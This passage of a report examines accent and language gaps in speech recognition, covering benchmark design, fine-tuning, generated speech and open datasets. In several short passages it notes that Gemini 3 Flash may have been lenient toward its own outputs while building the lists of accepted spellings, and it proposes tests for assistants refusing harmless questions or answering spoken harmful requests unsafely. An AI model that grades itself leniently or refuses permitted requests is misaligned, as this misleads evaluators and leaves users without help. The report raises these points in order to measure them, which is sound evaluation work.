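The ACLU filed the complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The filing starts an administrative process, not a trial. There seems to be no public decision, settlement or lawsuit as of December 2026. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, one of the groups representing the complainant, lists no outcome.

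Federal enforcement has weakened. HR Dive reports that the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination in early 2025, although the laws didn't change. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Enforcement therefore depends more on state agencies and private lawsuits.

In October the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another vendor, Criteria Corporation. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but it also raises the concern that AI video interviews work worse for people with accents. An ACLU lawyer said that both vendors and employers are legally obliged to vet such tools thoroughly. Vetting is a sensible way to avoid liability, but the federal statutes don't specify which accents to test or how large a performance gap is acceptable.

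New York City goes further than federal law. Since 2023 it has required employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias and to notify candidates. The audits must compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an employer could comply without checking whether the tool understands a candidate with a Vietnamese accent as well as one with an American accent. Neither the EU rules nor these US laws explicitly require a company to publish its results by accent or language.

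## Designing a test set that represents speakers

The EU AI Act will require "sufficiently representative" test data for some uses of AI, but developers still have to decide whom to record, how many people to record and under what conditions. Voice of India, the benchmark of Indian phone conversations, is a useful example because its makers have described most of their choices.

### Choosing the population

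A test set can represent everyone who lives in a place, everyone who speaks a language, or the people who already use a product. Existing users are the easiest to reach, but a test based on them leaves out anyone who has given up on the product.

To represent speakers of 15 languages across India, Bhogale and colleagues recruited and paid people through Josh Talks' online community, which has millions of users. This let them reach some people in rural areas with cheap phones and unreliable connections. Recruiting online probably missed many people who rarely use the internet, though they too may have to use speech software when they phone a bank or a hospital.

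*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that recruited speakers in person. Local coordinators travelled across 165 Indian districts and recorded 158,441 people talking about pictures. Because the prompts contained no text, people who can't read and speakers of unwritten languages could take part. Fieldwork is slow and expensive, though. VAANI needed three contractors for the recordings and has covered only about a fifth of India's districts, while Voice of India has speakers from 675.

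### How many people to record from each group

For Voice of India, Bhogale and colleagues grouped districts into 139 regional clusters, each meant to contain people who speak in a similar way. They matched each cluster's share of the recordings to its share of the population in India's 2011 census. This prevents a few big cities from dominating the results, although the census doesn't reflect the 15 years of migration since.

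The quotas seem to apply within each language, since Hindi has 47 hours of speech and Telugu has 52, even though Hindi has several times as many speakers. That is sensible, because otherwise Hindi would leave too little room for the smaller languages. But Josh Talks calculates the overall ranking by pooling the words from all the languages. Hindi supplies only about 9 percent of the hours, far below its speakers' share of the population, so the overall score doesn't reflect what a typical Indian would experience.

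The quotas are also set in hours rather than speakers. The 7,833 Telugu speakers supplied an average of 24 seconds each, while the 320 Kannada speakers averaged almost five minutes. The Kannada result is therefore less certain than one might expect from 25 hours of audio. VAANI avoids this problem by requiring at least 800 speakers in each district and accepting no more than 15 minutes from each speaker.

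A more basic weakness of proportional sampling is that it includes few speakers from small groups. If 1 percent of the population speaks a particular dialect, a proportional sample of 1,000 people will have ten speakers of it. By the formula given earlier, a test needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap in WER, and 140 to detect a 5-point gap. A proportional sample would need 3,500 people to include 35 speakers of this dialect, and 14,000 to include 140.

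The usual solution is to oversample, which means recording more people from small groups than their share of the population would justify. The overall average then has to weight each group by its true share:

overall WER = Σ w_g × WER_g,

where w_g is group g's share of the population. The table compares two ways of choosing 400 speakers from an invented population. The margins of error are 95 percent margins in percentage points and assume, like those numbers, a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers.

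| Group | Share of population | True WER | Proportional sample | Margin | Equal sample | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 6% | 280 | ±1.8 | 100 | ±2.9 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 100 | ±2.9 | 100 | ±2.9 |
| C | 4% | 20% | 16 | ±7.4 | 100 | ±2.9 |
| D | 1% | 30% | 4 | ±14.7 | 100 | ±2.9 |
| Weighted average | | 7.8% | 400 | ±1.5 | 400 | ±2.2 |

The equal sample needs weights because its unweighted average would be 16.5 percent, more than twice the true figure. Weighting corrects the average but leaves it only about as precise as one from a proportional sample of 180 people. For a test meant to reveal gaps between groups, that loss of precision is worth accepting because the equal sample cuts the margin of error for group D from almost 15 points to 3.

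Weighting can't make up for having too few speakers from a small group in a proportional sample, because giving group D's four speakers more weight adds no information about the rest of the group. A practical compromise is to set a minimum number of speakers for every group and allocate the remaining places in proportion to population.

*IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in 22 Indian languages, required at least 15 percent of speakers to come from each of four age brackets and at least 15 percent from each of four levels of education, including no schooling. Each set of minimums adds up to 60 percent, so recruiters could fill the remaining 40 percent with whoever was available. This flexibility matters in villages where few people have a postgraduate degree.

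### Labelling accents

*Accents in Speech Recognition* (Del Río, Miller and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways to label a speaker's accent. Speakers can describe it themselves, experts can judge it, researchers can infer it from a location, or software can classify it.

Letting speakers describe their own accents respects how they see themselves but produces untidy data. Contributors to the English part of Common Voice entered 14,822 different descriptions of their accents. Researchers who merged the duplicates still had 164 accents, only 16 of which came from the site's menu. Experts label accents more consistently, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. Software is cheap, but it can only assign accents it was trained to recognize, so it is least useful for the groups that developers of other systems have also neglected.

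Location is a convenient but often misleading guide to accent. For Earnings-22, a test set of 125 calls about companies' financial results, Del Río and colleagues labelled each call by the country of the company's headquarters, so a Danish company's call counts as Germanic even if the finance director is from Texas. They acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by collecting at least five calls from most countries, but their African group still consists of four calls from Ghana and one from Nigeria.

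Location is a better guide to how people speak when researchers know where each person comes from. VAANI's recruiters used identity documents to check that people were native to the area, and recorded how long they had lived there. The location labels seem to capture real differences in speech, because Hindi recognizers trained on one state's recordings did better on speech from nearby states than from distant ones. But accepting only native residents excludes migrants, for whom Voice of India reported some of its highest error rates.

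First language is a useful label for people speaking a second language, but much less useful for Hindi speakers from different regions. No label works for everyone, so a test should record each speaker's first language and other languages, where they grew up, where they live now and how they describe their own speech. Researchers can then group the same recordings in different ways and check whether a gap depends on the grouping.

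### Read or unscripted speech

If everyone reads the same sentences, researchers can compare accents without worrying about differences in wording. But as Del Río and colleagues point out, people seldom need software to transcribe something they are reading aloud, because the text already exists. Reading also removes hesitations, interruptions and most switching between languages.

Bhogale and colleagues chose to record phone conversations between pairs of people about everyday subjects such as travel and education, with an opening question and follow-up questions to keep them going. Each speaker had a separate channel, so transcribers could tell who had said what. This separation makes the test easier than some real uses. In 20,000 hours of audio from the transcription company Rev.com, more than 90 percent of three-minute stretches contained more than one speaker.

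Conversations between two people also differ from requests to a voice assistant. Someone paying a bill by voice must give names, amounts and account numbers, which may hardly come up in a chat about travel. IndicVoices therefore combines unscripted talk by one person (about 74 percent), conversation (17 percent) and reading (9 percent). The reading ensures that words such as "photosynthesis" appear. The speakers also acted out calls to taxi and food-delivery companies and gave scripted commands for payments, groceries and government services.

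Voice of India selected its recordings partly by vocabulary. Within each quota it favoured clips with rare words, giving the rarest words 100 times the weight of the most common ones. This gets more information out of each hour of transcription, but the clips contain more unusual words than ordinary calls do. The error rates may therefore be higher than callers would experience, even though the regions are in the right proportions.

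### Recording devices and poor audio

Speakers should record on the devices they normally use. Many Indians on low incomes use basic phones and automated phone menus, so Javed and colleagues recorded some of the speech over a telephone channel sampled at 8 kHz. This channel can't carry frequencies above 4 kHz, which contain much of the difference between "s" and "f". But if people use their own phones, one group may have worse microphones than another, so a test set should list the phone models, as VAANI did.

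Bhogale and colleagues used software to predict how people would rate each recording's sound quality, and removed recordings with low scores. Even among the recordings that remained, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 13.4 percent for the quarter with the best sound and 23.4 percent for the quarter with the worst. Removing the worst audio therefore makes systems look better than they are. Josh Talks says it deliberately kept some noisy audio, typically 3 to 7 percent in each language.

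Removing very poor audio from a test set can hide a gap between groups. Suppose a system has a word error rate of 15 percent on acceptable audio and 50 percent on very poor audio. If 10 percent of city calls and 30 percent of village calls are very poor, the true rates are 18.5 percent in the city and 25.5 percent in the village. Without the very poor audio, the measured rate would be 15 percent for both.

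Another filter used language-identification software to remove recordings that seemed to be in the wrong language. If the software mistakes an unusual dialect for another language, the test loses some of the speech that recognizers also transcribe poorly. Some filtering is necessary, since nobody can transcribe an unintelligible recording. But the makers of a test should publish how many recordings they removed from each group and ask people to transcribe a sample of those recordings.

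### Transcripts and accepted spellings

In the paper by Bhogale and colleagues, a native speaker checks each software-made draft transcript against the audio, and independent annotators then check it in six more rounds. Josh Talks describes six stages in total, including the software's draft, the lists of accepted spellings, and reviews of each recording by at least three native speakers. Three independent checks are still a lot, but they all start from the same draft, so it would be useful to transcribe some recordings from scratch for comparison.

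Annotators also have to understand the dialect. VAANI's transcribers had to come from the same district as the speaker, which made them less likely to replace local words with standard ones.

Voice of India lists 48 accepted spellings of the name "Amitabh Bachchan", because there are six ways to write the first word and eight to write the second. Josh Talks credits native-speaking linguists with making these lists, but according to the paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed the alternatives. The model was given the human transcript and the output of every system under test, and it later removed the alternatives it classed as invalid. Human reviewers examined only the remaining disagreements where at least four of the eight best systems agreed on an unlisted wording whose meaning was far from the reference.

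Gemini 3 Flash may have been lenient towards its own habits and those of Gemini 3 Pro, since both were among the systems under test. Any such bias was not enough to put Google first in April.

A more serious risk is that the lists could hide failures on dialects. If a Bhojpuri speaker uses a local word and most systems write the standard Hindi word with the same meaning, the AI might accept the Hindi word as a variant. The test would then count the transcription as correct even though it replaced the dialect word.

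Some evidence supports using AI for this work. When Bhogale and colleagues introduced the scoring method, they compared scores based on AI-generated lists with scores based on lists that people had corrected. Across 40,300 recordings, the AI-based scores explained 89 percent of the variation in the scores from corrected lists. However, that study used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given only the transcript and not the systems' output. The AI lists could also be slightly too generous on every recording, and the correlation could still be high. Native speakers could settle the question by checking a random sample of accepted variants in each language and publishing the share that are wrong.

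### Public or private test data

Public test data lets anyone check the transcripts and repeat the results, but developers can also train on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Voice of India therefore keeps most of its recordings private and tests systems on request. Its planned public sample for each language was to include audio, transcripts, accepted spellings and each system's output.

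If the public and private recordings come from the same pool, comparing a system's scores on them can reveal overfitting. A system that scores much better on the public part was probably trained on it.

Even a private test set isn't completely private. Eleven of the 14 systems in the paper were commercial services that run on their developers' computers, so those companies received the audio during testing. They didn't receive the correct transcripts, which makes cheating harder, but a company could in principle keep the recordings and transcribe them itself. Contracts can forbid this, and replacing part of the test every year would also limit the damage.

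The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders have to trust the people who run it. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that Josh Talks and AI4Bharat now present Voice of India as an independent platform and have extended it to safety, cultural appropriateness and legal reasoning. But AI4Bharat also builds recognizers that appear in the rankings, and someone who worked at Sarvam, whose system came first in April, co-wrote the paper that introduced the scoring method. These connections are a good reason to have somebody else inspect the private data, though they don't show that the results are wrong.

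Most systems' error rates fell between April and August, which illustrates the problem. For instance, the Hindi error rate for AI4Bharat's IndicConformer fell from 8.2 to 6.5 percent, although Josh Talks' August report describes the same 536 hours of speech. The team may have used a newer version of the model, different settings or longer lists of accepted spellings. An outsider can't tell which from the scores.

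Unlike a test set, training data becomes more valuable when more developers use it. BMZ Digital.Global's *Building an Open and Responsible Voice Technology Ecosystem* (2026), a policy report on India, recommends treating large, reusable speech datasets as public goods. VAANI takes this approach and lets anyone download its recordings. Pulikodan and colleagues removed names and other identifying details, but they acknowledge that people could misuse the recordings for voice cloning. A voice can also identify someone without a name attached. The best arrangement is probably open training data and a mostly private test, provided that an outside auditor can examine the test.

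### Recorded or synthetic voices

Synthetic speech takes much less work to produce than recordings. The RedVox safety benchmark needed 52 volunteers to produce 135 minutes of speech. A voice generator could produce that much in a few hours, and nobody would have to transcribe it, because the text already exists. Synthetic speech also gives researchers more control, since they can have one voice ask a question in two accents or add a new question in every existing voice.

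Synthetic speech can misrepresent real accents. In the tests described earlier, listeners often didn't recognize the accents of ready-made voices, and clones of people with strong accents sounded less like the originals. A system could do well on synthetic Nigerian English because the generator made it sound more American. Generators also work worst for languages with little recorded speech, which are often the ones that most need testing.

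Synthetic voices are good for searching through thousands of questions for possible problems, or for changing one feature of a voice at a time, but the published results for each group should come from recordings of real people. Researchers can check the synthetic voices by having people record a random tenth of the same questions. If the gaps in results between accents clearly differ between the synthetic and recorded versions, the synthetic results aren't a safe substitute.

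### The human cost of recording safety tests

Safety tests require people to say things they would not normally say. RedVox's volunteers had to read harmful requests and insulting stereotypes aloud. Savoldi and colleagues gave each person only about 30 to 40 items, encouraged breaks and let people skip anything. They also asked separately for consent to publish the recordings, and volunteers could later withdraw that consent.

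Only half of the 52 volunteers agreed to publication. Seven of the nine Italian speakers agreed, but only three of the eight French speakers and three of the eight Spanish speakers did. Refusals can therefore leave a carefully balanced sample unbalanced. A team that wants 50 voices it can publish in each group may have to recruit 100 or more people per group.

In a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5 percent of respondents said they were uncomfortable or very uncomfortable with releasing harmful content in their own voice. Respondents were much more comfortable releasing the same kind of content as text. The published percentages imply that 39 of the volunteers answered, so 61.5 percent is 24 people.

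About 56 percent of respondents said they felt more personally responsible for the content when they spoke it than when they wrote it, and another 23 percent said they probably did. About 44 percent feared that someone could identify their voice, and another 18 percent said they probably did. A few mentioned the difficulty of finding somewhere private to say such things aloud.

These volunteers were unpaid researchers who worked on speech or AI safety and understood the project's purpose. People without that background might be less willing to take part, particularly if a recording heard out of context could get them in trouble with an employer, their family or the police. Paying them might increase participation, but it could also put pressure on people who need the money.

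### Anonymised voices and closed platforms

Nearly half of the respondents wanted software to anonymise their voices. Such software changes the qualities that identify a person while keeping the words. For an accent test, it must also keep the accent, which is difficult because an accent is part of what makes a voice recognisable. If the software weakens accents, as voice cloning did in the Mandarin study, it will remove the feature the test is supposed to examine.

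A team can use harmless sentences to check whether anonymised recordings preserve accent gaps. It runs the original and anonymised recordings through several recognizers and compares the error rates for each group. If the original voices show a gap of 10 points and the anonymised ones a gap of 3, the anonymised voices aren't suitable for measuring accent gaps, though they could still be useful for comparing languages. Cloning a volunteer's voice to say the harmful words wouldn't protect the volunteer, because listeners could still connect the words with that person.

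Savoldi and colleagues suggest a platform to which developers submit their models, so that the recordings never become public. This would have let them use all 52 voices in their published benchmark, but they had no long-term funding for it. The main expense is paying people to maintain the platform, protect the recordings and deal with requests for years. The computing for a full run of the benchmark on three commercial models cost only about $138.

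A platform can run downloadable models on its own computers, but to test a commercial model it usually has to send the audio to the developer. Volunteers need to know this before they agree. Outsiders also can't check a closed platform's data, which is a weakness of Voice of India too. An independent auditor with access to the recordings could check the data for them without making anything public.

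### A minimum specification for one city

Suppose a company wants to offer a voice assistant in Bengaluru in Kannada, Tamil, Hindi and English. The following test is small enough for one company to afford. Local speakers and population figures should determine the final groups, but these eight are a reasonable start:

| Language of the request | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | Grew up in Bengaluru | Grew up in northern Karnataka |
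| Tamil | Grew up in Bengaluru | Grew up in Tamil Nadu |
| Hindi | First language is Hindi | First language is from southern India |
| English | First language is Kannada | First language is from north-east India |

The company recruits 50 speakers for each group, or 400 in total, with equal numbers of women and men. At least eight in each group are over 60, and at least eight in each non-English group have had no schooling. With the same standard deviation as before, 50 speakers per group are enough to detect a gap of about 8 points between two groups. The company recruits half of the speakers in person so that the test doesn't depend only on people who are already online.

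Each person uses their own phone to make 20 everyday requests, such as calling a contact, paying a bill or finding an address. Pictures and spoken descriptions explain the tasks, so nobody has to read. Some requests need only a one-word answer, because single words are especially hard to recognize. Each person also talks freely for three minutes. Half of the recordings are made in noisy places, and the company keeps poor audio unless two native speakers agree that they can't understand it.

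**Transcripts.** Two people from the speaker's own group transcribe the free speech independently, and a third resolves disagreements. Native speakers approve every accepted spelling. The 20 hours of free speech would make about 11,400 clips of Voice of India's average length. At the speeds that Bhogale and colleagues measured on another dataset, transcribing them twice and checking the spellings would take about 1,140 hours, or roughly seven months of work for one person.

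Native speakers write 100 harmful requests for each language, including local insults and scams that a translated English test would miss. Each volunteer speaks ten of them in full, so five people in each group say every request. This gives 500 answers per group. If the answers were independent, about 430 per group would be enough to detect an increase in unsafe answers from 5 to 10 percent. But each speaker and each request appears more than once, so the answers aren't fully independent, and the test can reliably detect only a somewhat larger increase.

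Each person also makes three requests for urgent help, such as help with an overdose, and asks three harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. These show whether the assistant fails to help or refuses too much. Volunteers can skip the harmful requests without losing pay, and the company recruits replacements for those who do. A local university holds the recordings and runs the test, under a contract that forbids the company from keeping the audio.

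**Reporting.** For each group, the company publishes:

- the number of speakers, and how many recordings it excluded and why;
- the word error rate and the share of everyday tasks completed;
- the shares of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers and to answers that were safe by accident;
- the shares of urgent requests that got no useful help and of harmless questions that the assistant refused;
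- a 95 percent margin of error for each result, calculated by resampling speakers instead of recordings.

The university also publishes the result for the worst-served group and an average weighted by the city's population. If each comparison has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the eight groups will appear significantly different from the average by luck. The university therefore keeps enough money to record 50 more people from any group with an unexpected result.

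The university runs the same recordings through every new version of the assistant before release. Comparing each speaker's results before and after the update removes most of the variation between people. If the changes in speakers' word error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 speakers are enough to detect an average increase of 2 points in a group's rate. The company agrees in advance to delay a release if any group's rate rises by more than 2 points, even if the city-wide average improves. Each year the university replaces a fifth of the speakers so that the assistant can't gradually become tuned to the same 400 voices.

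## Training data that narrows the gap, and its limits

When a test shows that a speech system serves some group badly, the developer has four main ways to improve it:

- Record people from the group, transcribe the recordings and retrain the model with them. This costs the most, and few organizations can afford to train a large model.
- Fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on speech from the group. This takes much less data and computing, but the model can get worse at other things.
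- Generate artificial speech in the missing accent. This saves the cost of recording people, but only helps if the generator produces useful pronunciations.
- Rebalance the training so that errors on the worst-served group count for more. This needs a group label for each recording, and it can't supply voices that the data lacks.

### How much fine-tuning helps

Some of the best recent evidence covers 19 African languages. In *WAXAL*, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of people describing pictures and fine-tuned three models on them, separately for each language. They tested the models on speakers who weren't in the training data. The table shows the average word error rates in percent.

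| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n (Google) | 98.1 | 43.4 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 122.5 | 51.2 |
| MMS-1B (Meta) | 51.2 | 40.1 |

The MMS figures cover the 17 languages that the original model could transcribe. The published average after training is 42.3 percent, but it includes two more languages, so it isn't comparable with the figure before training.

In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) used the same collection and got lower error rates by starting from Meta's newer Omnilingual model. The best untuned model that covered all 19 languages had an average error rate of 52.3 percent, while a fine-tuned version less than a quarter of its size averaged 31.5 percent. The gains varied widely by language. The error rate for Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, fell from 85.2 to 36.6 percent, but the rate for Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, fell only from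 84.3 to 69.2 percent. In Lingala, MMS without any extra training was slightly better than every fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning can also fail. After training on Malagasy, Whisper Large v3 still had an error rate above 100 percent, mostly because it kept repeating the same word. In Amharic, more than half of its transcripts contained broken characters. Diack and colleagues attribute this to the way Whisper splits Amharic letters into smaller pieces. That can't be the whole explanation, because Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Whisper model that splits text in the same way, and it reached error rates of 29.6 percent in Amharic and 18.8 percent in Malagasy. The training settings seem a more likely cause, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't learn a language.

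The WAXAL languages each have at least 25 hours of transcribed training speech. Liang used much less, training models on 10 to 120 minutes of fieldwork recordings in each of five endangered languages. Each training run took an hour or less on a single graphics card. Accuracy improved quickly at first and began to level off after about one hour of speech. With only ten minutes of Cicipu, a Nigerian language whose transcripts use 93 different characters, the models got almost every character wrong.

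Liang trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for MMS, but trained all of the parameters of XLS-R, another Meta model. MMS did better with less than an hour of speech, and XLS-R caught up by two hours. This doesn't show that adapters are better in themselves, because MMS had already been trained to transcribe over a thousand languages, while XLS-R had been trained only on untranscribed audio.

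Some errors persisted even with two hours of speech. In Cicipu, holding a consonant for longer can change the meaning of a word, but XLS-R shortened or dropped a third of the long consonants. It made the opposite mistake about 1 percent of the time. The results may also overstate both models' accuracy, because many of the test speakers were also in the training data. This overlap is realistic for a linguist who works with the same few people, but less so for a public service.

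More data doesn't guarantee a large gain. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) used 1,367 hours of subtitled Swiss broadcasts, but Whisper's error rate on Swiss German only fell from about 28.6 to 25.6 percent. An earlier attempt by other researchers had made the results worse. Whisper already handled standard German, so it had less to learn than in Wolaytta. Some of the remaining errors are matters of style, since Whisper tends to shorten what people say and change the tense.

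Fine-tuning can help the people with the worst transcripts the most. *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) reports results for 124 new speakers with speech impairments, which cause some of the same problems as accents. Fine-tuning removed 20 percent of the errors in the mildest group and 41 percent in the most severe group, where the character error rate fell from 51.9 to 30.6 percent.

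The same study shows why a test needs new sentences as well as new speakers. In a separate analysis of the 30 speakers it transcribed worst, the tuned model had a character error rate of 5.8 percent on sentences from the training data and 29.0 percent on new ones. Choosing speakers by the model's errors exaggerates that contrast, but a developer who tested only on training sentences could badly overestimate the improvement.

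### What other speakers can lose

Fine-tuning a model can make it worse for other speakers, because it changes parameters the model also uses for them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Olufemi and colleagues measured it by leaving out one African language, fine-tuning Omnilingual on the other 18, and testing it on the one left out. They did this for seven languages, and the error rate rose for all of them, by 6 to 47 percentage points. On Malagasy, it rose from 28.5 to 75.5 percent. When they trained the model on Malagasy itself, the rate was 11.7 percent.

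A model trained on one style of speech can also get worse at another style in the same language. Training on the picture descriptions raised Omnilingual's average error rate on read speech from 36.7 to 42.0 percent across six languages. But Whisper had little ability in these languages to lose, and Diack and colleagues found that similar training lowered its error rate on read speech from 104.7 to 59.0 percent.

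Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even in the target language. *BuzzASR* (2026) describes versions of Whisper fine-tuned separately for more than 100 languages. The error rate for Maltese fell from 26.4 to 2.7 percent. For Marathi it rose from 20.3 to 49.2 percent with the best of three training methods, while an Omnilingual model without fine-tuning had an error rate of 6.2 percent. Developers therefore have to be willing to discard a fine-tuned model that does worse than the original.

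A higher error rate after tuning may not mean that a model transcribes speech less accurately. In *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025), versions of Whisper tuned to British regional speech had higher error rates than the original on a baseline set of recordings. A manual check found that many of the extra "errors" were differences in spacing, spelling or how times were written. The tuned models also made real mistakes that the original did not, so some of the loss in accuracy may be real.

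One way to protect other speakers is to keep the original model and send only some callers to the tuned one, but the system then has to identify those callers. Another is to train one model on everyone's speech together. Olufemi and colleagues trained a single model on all 19 languages, and its average error rate was one point higher than that of 19 separate models. For a company that serves many languages, having only one model to maintain is worth that small increase in errors. It is important that the training data include every group that will use the model.

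Before tuning a model, a developer should try the newest ones. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) describes models tuned on Malay telephone speech. Tuning cut the word error rate of one of them, Granite Speech 2B, from 79.6 percent to 49.2 percent on a broad Malay test. But on the test's phone calls, the best tuned model had an error rate of 11.2 percent, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had a rate of 7.3 percent without tuning.

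### Generated speech and the street-name study

Recording people from every language background saying every name in a city would be very expensive. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated speech could replace some of those recordings.

To measure the problem, the researchers first asked 78 people in the US to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names, and ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average the models got 44 percent of the names wrong. (A summary by the company Together AI, *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), gives 39 percent.) Accuracy was 64 percent for people whose only primary language was English and 46 percent for people with other primary languages, though there were only ten people in the second group.

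Ordinary error rates hid much of this. Whisper Large got 14 percent of all words wrong but 27 percent of the street names. Telling some of the models that the user was about to give an address hardly helped. When Zhou and colleagues supplied the full list of 29 streets, the models still picked the right one only 76 percent of the time, so unfamiliar names were not the only problem.

They also looked up the street names transcribed by Whisper Base, a small model, on Google Maps. The average distance from the intended street was 1.26 miles for people whose only primary language was English and 2.4 miles for the other group. A larger model would probably have transcribed more of the names correctly.

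Cloning the voices of people with foreign accents failed to produce accented training data, because the cloning software, XTTS, gave the clones American or British accents. XTTS tends to use the accent of the language it is speaking, so Zhou and colleagues then had it produce, for example, a Spanish sentence containing an English street name, which it pronounced in a Spanish way. They cut out the name, checked it by ear and repeated the process in 16 languages.

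Training on fewer than 1,000 of these clips considerably improved Whisper Base's performance on recordings of real people. Compared with the original model, accuracy rose by 116 percent for people whose primary languages didn't include English, and by 60 percent for multilingual people who named English as one of theirs. Together AI describes the result as up to 60 percent fewer errors, which is a different measure. For example, if accuracy rises by 60 percent, from 40 to 64 percent, errors fall from 60 to 36 percent, a 40 percent reduction.

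Most of the gain seems to depend on training with the street names used in the test. When the generated clips contained different streets, accuracy rose only from a little over 40 percent to 46 percent. Accuracy improved more for people with the worst original transcripts, but some of that would happen by chance, since unusually bad scores tend to move towards the average when measured again.

This limit matters a lot for a general assistant, whose developers can't know in advance which names people will say, but less for a taxi company, which can download a list of every street in its city.

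It is also unclear how much the accents themselves contributed. Training on speech from one language didn't particularly help speakers of that language, and Vietnamese speakers benefited even though XTTS doesn't support Vietnamese. Clips from all 16 languages together worked better than clips from any one of them. The model may have needed varied pronunciations of the names rather than any particular accent. Training on the same names in an equally large variety of American voices would help test this.

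### Making the worst-served group count more

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's output is:

average loss = Σ p_g L_g,

where p_g is group g's share of the training data and L_g is the model's loss on that group. A small group counts for little here, just as it does in an average error rate, so training can favour a change that helps a large group slightly and harms a small one a lot.

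Something like this may have happened when Olufemi and colleagues trained their 19-language model for four times as long. The error rate fell from 40.5 to 36.7 percent for Tigrinya, which had a lot of data, but rose from 33.1 to 35.0 percent for Acholi, which had 26 hours.

An alternative called group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

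worst-group loss = max L_g.

As training proceeds, the software checks each group's loss and gives more weight to groups where it is high. This has a weakness for speech, because a common type of loss tends to be higher for longer recordings. A language with long recordings can therefore get extra weight even when the model already transcribes it well.

*CTC-DRO* (2025) introduced a version of group DRO adapted to speech recognition. In all five sets of languages tested, the highest character error rate for any language was lower with this method than with ordinary training or standard group DRO. In some cases a different language became the worst-served, as one would expect if the method had helped the original one.

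Rebalancing can still go wrong if a group's transcripts are full of mistakes, because the group's loss will stay high and the method will keep giving those mistakes more weight. It also can't do much for a group with very few speakers. Mozilla's Common Voice collection has 10 hours of Mbum from seven people, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026). Giving those hours more weight would mostly teach a model to recognize those seven voices.

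### The large speech collections

Three large projects now supply much of the open speech data for neglected languages. The table gives their approximate size.

| Collection | Hours of speech | Hours with transcripts | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAANI | 31,278 | 2,122 | 105 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| WAXAL, for recognition | 14,140 | 2,340 | 19 | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Common Voice, read speech | 38,932 | 25,886 checked | 289 | CC0 |

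CC-BY lets anyone use the recordings, including commercially, if they credit the source. Under CC0, the owner gives up their rights as far as the law allows.

The Indian Institute of Science and the research centre ARTPARK run VAANI, with funding from Google. They eventually aim to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech from about a million people in all 773 of India's districts, according to Project Vaani's *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*. The number of languages makes the current collection look more balanced than it is. When the project's figures for each state are added up, Hindi accounts for nearly half of the hours, while Bhojpuri has about 490 hours and Paniya, a language of southern India, has about four minutes.

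Pulikodan and colleagues had only 5 to 10 percent of VAANI's audio transcribed, to save money. The rest is still useful because a model can learn the sounds of a language from untranscribed audio, then learn to transcribe speech from the transcribed part.

Google developed WAXAL with African universities and other organizations, including Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana. These partners led the data collection and kept ownership of the data. The project also has 247 hours of studio recordings for building synthetic voices, which bring the total to 27 languages. Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili appear only in the studio recordings, so WAXAL has no everyday speech for training speech recognizers in some of Africa's most widely spoken languages.

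Common Voice is the largest of the three, but its recordings are of people reading sentences aloud. Mozilla also has a newer and much smaller collection of spontaneous speech. The Common Voice total in the table comes from Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025), and a later release added 598 hours. Some languages have far more hours than others. English has 3,766 hours from almost 100,000 speakers, according to the English datasheet.

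In September 2026 the Gates Foundation brought together a coalition to expand this kind of work. Its members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, AI4Bharat and the African research network Masakhane. The coalition aims to help an estimated 3.4 billion more people use AI in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. The members plan to build open datasets and benchmarks and get developers to use them.

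The commitment sets no target for hours of speech and doesn't define how well a system must work to count. Its claim that "the barrier is no longer the technology" is too optimistic for some languages, since the best fine-tuned model still gets more than two-thirds of the words wrong in Ikposo after training on about 80 hours of it. Money for data would help many languages, but the coalition should publish error rates for each one, not just the number of people it has nominally reached.

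### Open release or community control

The main argument for open release is that small developers can use the data too. A university in Kampala can download WAXAL and build a recognizer without negotiating with anyone. If every dataset had its own owner and contract, large companies with lawyers would probably cope better than start-ups.

The main argument for community control is that people should have a say in how others use their voices, and a share in the benefits. Under CC-BY, a company can train a product on volunteers' speech and sell it back to them without paying them. The Mozilla Foundation says it aims to shift "from extraction to collaboration". Contributors to WAXAL's transcripts were paid, but the native speakers who reviewed Olufemi and colleagues' models were volunteers, some of whom could become co-authors.

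Paying speakers wouldn't prevent surveillance. A government that wants to monitor phone calls in a minority language currently needs people who understand it. A good recognizer would let it search thousands of calls for particular words. The recordings can also reveal who the speakers are. VAANI publishes each speaker's postcode, gender, languages and length of residence, which could be enough to identify someone in a small community.

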